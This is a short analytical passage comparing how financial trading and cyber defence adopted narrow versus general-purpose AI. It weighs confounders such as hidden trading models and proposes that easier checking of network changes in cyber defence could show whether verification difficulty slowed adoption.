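Financial trading and cyber defence both involve intense rivalry and high stakes, yet both adopted narrow AI first, so those two conditions alone don't lead a field to adopt general-purpose AI before narrow AI. Two cases can't prove that time limits and checking explain the difference between them. General-purpose models may be good at finding software flaws because AI companies have worked especially hard on programming, and Anthropic funded much of the searching. Trading firms have a strong incentive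 to hide a general-purpose model that makes money, so public trials may overrepresent failures.

Cyber defence may soon be a better test, because checking could become easier while the opponents and the stakes stay much the same. If defenders learn to try each patch or firewall rule on a realistic copy of their network first, and then let general models make more changes without approval, that would be good evidence that the difficulty of checking had held them back.
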